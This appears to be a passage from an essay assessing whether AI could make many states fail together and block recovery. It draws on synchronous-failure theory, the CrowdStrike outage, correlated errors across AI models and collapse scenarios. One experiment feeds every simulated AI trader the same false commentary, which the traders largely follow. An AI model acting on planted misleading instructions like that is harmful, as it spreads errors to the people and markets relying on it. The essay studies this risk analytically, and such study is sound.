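When a cyberattack closes a hospital, ambulances take its patients to the next one. Larger failures have usually been contained too. Italy led a multinational force into Albania after order broke down there in 1997, and the rest of the world carried on while Somalia had no government. For premise 5 to be true, many places would have to fail at about the same time, the damage would have to spread through the links between them, neighbours would have to be unable to help, and recovery would have to stall for generations.

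### Synchronous failure

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) presents the best-known theory of how this could happen. It argues that global crises will increasingly come from three long-term trends. People are using more of the planet's resources, their economies and technologies are becoming more closely connected, and their institutions and technologies are becoming more alike. Connections help a failure spread, and similarity means that whatever breaks one system will probably break the others.

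In their theory, a crisis develops through three processes:

- *Long fuse, big bang*: pressure builds slowly until it exceeds a system's ability to cope, and the system then changes suddenly.
- *Simultaneous stresses*: several pressures act on a system together, often doing more damage than the sum of their separate effects.
- *Ramifying cascade*: a failure spreads from one part of a network to the next.

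A system is overloaded when the ratio of stress to coping capacity is above 1. AI could change both. If the ratio starts at 0.8, a 15% rise in stress takes it to 0.92, and a 15% fall in coping capacity takes it to 0.94. Both changes together take it to 1.08. Nobody can reliably measure stress or coping capacity for a whole society, so the ratio is more useful for explaining an overload than for predicting one.

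Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is the 2008 crisis. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in the summer, while American banks held huge amounts of bad mortgage debt. They suggest that expensive petrol helped push commuters in distant suburbs into default. Mortgage defaults had been rising since 2007, so oil probably made the crisis worse rather than starting it. But the later stages fit the theory well. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks couldn't tell which of their partners were solvent and stopped dealing with one another, and world trade plunged.

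Food prices had also nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008, partly because farming uses so much energy. Several countries then banned food exports. Each ban protected people at home but raised prices for everyone else, so the crisis was partly a failure of coordination.

Coordination also stopped the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks injected trillions of dollars, governments took over failing banks, and the world economy was growing again by 2010. The crisis is good evidence that a failure can spread worldwide within weeks, but it also shows that governments can contain one when they act together.

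Researchers now often use the word "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that make one another worse. They distinguish crises that share a cause from chains in which one crisis sets off the next. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a shared cause, since it disrupted energy and food supplies at once. Crises can also form a loop, as when a recession brings nationalists to power and their trade barriers deepen the recession. Critics say that crises have always overlapped and the word adds little. The distinction between shared causes and chains is still useful here, because cutting the links between countries stops a chain but doesn't stop a cause that reaches them all directly.

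### Ten states

If ten states each have a 5% chance of failing in a given decade, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in that decade is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

The states could also share a cause of failure that has a 4% chance of occurring during the decade. If it occurs, each state has a 90% chance of failing. Otherwise, each has a 1.5% chance. A state's overall risk is still about 5%, because 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.015 ≈ 0.05.

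| | Independent failures | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular state fails | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 40% | 17% |
| Chance that at least half fail | 1 in 16,000 | 4% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 1.4% |

The shared cause makes it less likely that at least one state fails, but far more likely that they all do. In most decades, this world would look safer than the first one. Studying one state at a time wouldn't reveal the danger either, since each state's risk is the same in both worlds.

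### Shared software and shared mistakes

Widely used software has already caused failures in many countries at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Nearly all the affected computers were working again within about ten days.

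AI could create more dependence of this kind. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, points out that a firm can't see how many others rely on the same few AI suppliers, and can't fix the problem with its own controls. Even if each firm chose sensibly, one fault could affect them all at once.

Backups help less than one might expect when they run on the same AI model as the system they back up. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), AI agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models with invented numbers to reach a similar conclusion, that redundancy protects against the separate faults of individual agents but not against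 a fault in the AI model they share.

Using several suppliers may not prevent widespread failures, because different models may fail together if developers trained them on similar data, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. After removing each model's response to the gap between a share's price and its true value, they found that the remaining variation in decisions was correlated across models. This limited the benefit of averaging more models. The variance, which measures how widely decisions scattered, was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for the average of any number of models. Even a thousand such models would therefore be about as good as two independent ones. More capable models were more strongly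 correlated, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company, but the sample was small, with only 21 pairs of models.

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets. AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than traders who bought and sold at random, and adding more AI traders made prices more accurate. But when every AI trader received the same false commentary, which said the true value was 25–30% lower than the figure displayed, errors grew with the number of AI traders and reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed instructions. Real markets include people who profit from correcting such mistakes.

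There is decent evidence that AI can make companies fail together, but much more would have to go wrong for states to fail together. A bank can switch off a faulty model, and a court can go back to having clerks read the files if it still employs clerks.

### The same pressures everywhere

Attackers could also cause simultaneous failures deliberately. But the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 mostly stole data, and shutting down power or water in dozens of countries on the same day would be much harder. Equipment differs between utilities, and an attacker who waits to strike everywhere at once gives defenders more time to notice.

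The most plausible shared cause of failures across countries is probably that people almost everywhere can use much the same chatbots. Within the same few years, courts could face longer filings, voters could see more fake content, and treasuries could collect less tax on wages. This damage doesn't need to spread from one government to another, because AI reaches each of them directly.

Even so, the same technology can have different effects in similar places. In 2025, new social court cases rose about twice as fast in Hesse as in North Rhine-Westphalia, a neighbouring German state with the same benefits law. Countries differ far more than these two states do in their finances, courts and public trust, so some would break down years before others, and their neighbours could learn from what happened.

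### Losing the ability to contain a failure

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask what would stop a local AI failure from becoming a global catastrophe. Spare equipment, other suppliers and emergency services usually would, but a failure can also disrupt the response to it. If the phone network goes down, repair crews can't organise, which prolongs the outage.

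They treat the loss of coordination as a central reason containment fails. A country may have enough engineers, generators and fuel and still suffer badly if nobody knows where to send them or has the authority to decide.

A simple model shows why this could matter so much. Imagine that each failed service would knock out two others if nobody intervened, and that responders prevent a share *c* of these further failures. Each failure then leads to 2(1 − *c*) more, and a single initial failure grows on average to

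1 / (1 − 2(1 − *c*))

failures in total, as long as *c* is above one half. If responders prevent 80% of the further failures, the total is about 1.7. At 60% it is 5. At 50% or below, the average total has no limit in this model. A modest loss of coordination could therefore turn a nuisance into a disaster, although a real cascade eventually runs out of things to break, and grid operators can disconnect a region to protect the rest.

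Sienicki and Sienicki use the symbol *K*<sub>coord</sub> for a society's ability to coordinate, but describe it as schematic and "not a calibrated index". They don't estimate how much coordination any country has, how much AI might remove, or where containment would break down. They identify what someone would have to measure to test premise 5. Their analysis also allows for towns and districts to keep coordinating after national arrangements fail, as Somali clans did.

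### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A *decisive* catastrophe results from a single event, typically a superintelligent AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. Collapse through lost coordination would be an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down.

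Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

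One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but not that the damage would last. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and had more than made up the loss by the end of 2021. Connections between countries spread the virus, but they also allowed scientists to share its genome within weeks and develop vaccines within a year.

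The scenario also assumes that no large group of countries remains able to help, which is the step that most needs an argument. Still, the distinction between decisive and accumulating harm is useful because it affects what people should look for. Tests of one powerful AI system might reveal a decisive danger but wouldn't reveal harm building up across courts, elections and power companies. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find.

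### Why failures might stay local

A failed state usually has neighbours that can send aid, take in refugees or seize its territory, so every strong state that survives makes a wider collapse less likely. In a talk reported by Utah State University, Tainter said global connections let people support neighbours in crisis but could also lead to total global collapse.

Essential supplies and knowledge are also widely spread. The world's grain stocks usually equal around 30% of a year's consumption, although China holds more than half of them. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic has over a million seed samples from nearly every country. One surviving copy of key data can be enough to rebuild a system. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack wiped almost every copy of the directory that the shipping company Maersk needed to run its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power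 cut had taken the computer offline before the attack, and Maersk used that copy to rebuild the network in about ten days.

Political differences reduce the danger too. China largely escaped the CrowdStrike failure because few Chinese organisations used the software. Suppose the ten states in the earlier example were split into two groups of five, with a shared cause of failure within each group and the two causes independent of each other. All ten states would then fail only if both causes occurred. The chance of all ten failing would be about 1 in 1,800, compared with 1 in 72 when a single cause affects all ten. Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement on AI harder, but it also stops the whole world from relying on the same software.

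This protection is weaker if rivals' models make similar mistakes, as the trading experiment suggests they may. It also disappears if the first group's failure harms the second through war or lost trade.

### Populations that can't feed themselves

Homer-Dixon and colleagues doubt that outside help will be as available as it used to be. Most past crises were regional, so unaffected societies could send money, food and expertise. In a tightly connected world, the countries that would normally help may be in trouble themselves.

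People also rely more on others to survive than they used to. When a Bronze Age palace fell, most of its subjects were farmers who could go on growing food, even though their rulers depended on imported tin. In the United States today, fewer than 2% of workers farm. About half the world's people eat food that farmers could not grow without synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mostly from natural gas. Cities need electricity to pump water, refrigerate medicine and process grocery payments.

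Repairs can take a long time even with outside help. Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017. Thousands of workers came from the mainland United States, yet the last neighbourhoods waited about 11 months for electricity. Researchers attribute nearly 3,000 deaths to the storm and its aftermath. If the mainland had lost power too, those workers would have stayed home. In such a wide outage, spare parts would also run short, because a utility can wait more than two years for a new large transformer.

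This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a modern collapse to be as survivable as an ancient one, but it addresses only how bad a global breakdown would be, not how likely. Governments know how much depends on the grid, so they would probably protect it ahead of almost everything else.

### Could people rebuild industrial society?

Premise 5 also requires the loss to last for generations. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that collapse and recover. It describes recovery by the fraction of knowledge, technology and resources that survives and the delay before rebuilding. People can act in advance to increase that fraction and shorten the delay.

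Recovery time depends on how much capacity a society keeps and how soon it starts rebuilding. As a rough illustration, a society that keeps 60% of its original capacity, starts rebuilding after five years and then grows by 1% a year would recover fully in about 56 years. One that keeps 20% and starts after 50 years would need about 212 years at the same growth rate. Survivors might grow faster than 1%, since copying a known technology is easier than inventing it. At 3%, the second society would need about 104 years, which is still several generations.

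Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* (2014) sets out what survivors would need to know to restart farming, medicine, power generation and communications. But someone who has only read about how to make glass or deliver a baby may still do it badly. If AI had already led people to stop learning such skills, as the knowledge-collapse model predicts, fewer survivors would have them. An AI model on a solar-powered laptop could answer questions that a book doesn't cover, at least until the laptop broke and survivors couldn't replace it.

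Fuel might be a bigger obstacle. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even from enormous losses, but he sees this depletion as a reason to leave some easily reached coal in the ground. Survivors would have advantages that eighteenth-century Britain lacked, including vast quantities of refined metal in the ruins and the knowledge that electric motors and vaccines work. They could also make iron with charcoal instead of coal, as Brazil already does on an industrial scale.

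Nobody has seen an industrial civilization collapse worldwide, so these arguments can't settle how long recovery would take. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove recovery is impossible, and that anyone claiming permanent loss needs to explain what would keep blocking recovery. Premise 5 is easier to satisfy because it requires recovery to fail only for generations, not permanently. But recovery would have to stall almost everywhere, since a single region that kept its factories and universities could help the others rebuild.

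### Less able to handle other dangers

Weakened coordination could do great harm even if it never caused a collapse by itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a very dangerous pandemic this century, and a 5% chance that governments would fail to contain it. The chance of an uncontained pandemic is then 1%. If AI raised the chance of failure to 15% by spreading mistrust and overloading public offices, the chance of an uncontained pandemic would triple to 3%.

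Governments have coordinated against disease even while they were enemies. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a global campaign against smallpox and donated vaccine, and the United States supplied money and experts. By 1980 the disease was gone. To cooperate, the two sides needed reliable reports of where people were sick.

Leaders in a military crisis also have to judge whether a rival's promise is credible and whether a report of an attack is true. If convincing fakes are common, a leader may act on a false message or ignore a real one.

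Coordination also affects how safely people develop AI. A company that wants to test a model for another six months may release it now if it expects competitors not to wait. An agreement to slow down would work only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it. If AI made monitoring and credible commitments harder, it would weaken some of the main ways of controlling AI, even if courts, tax offices and power grids kept working.
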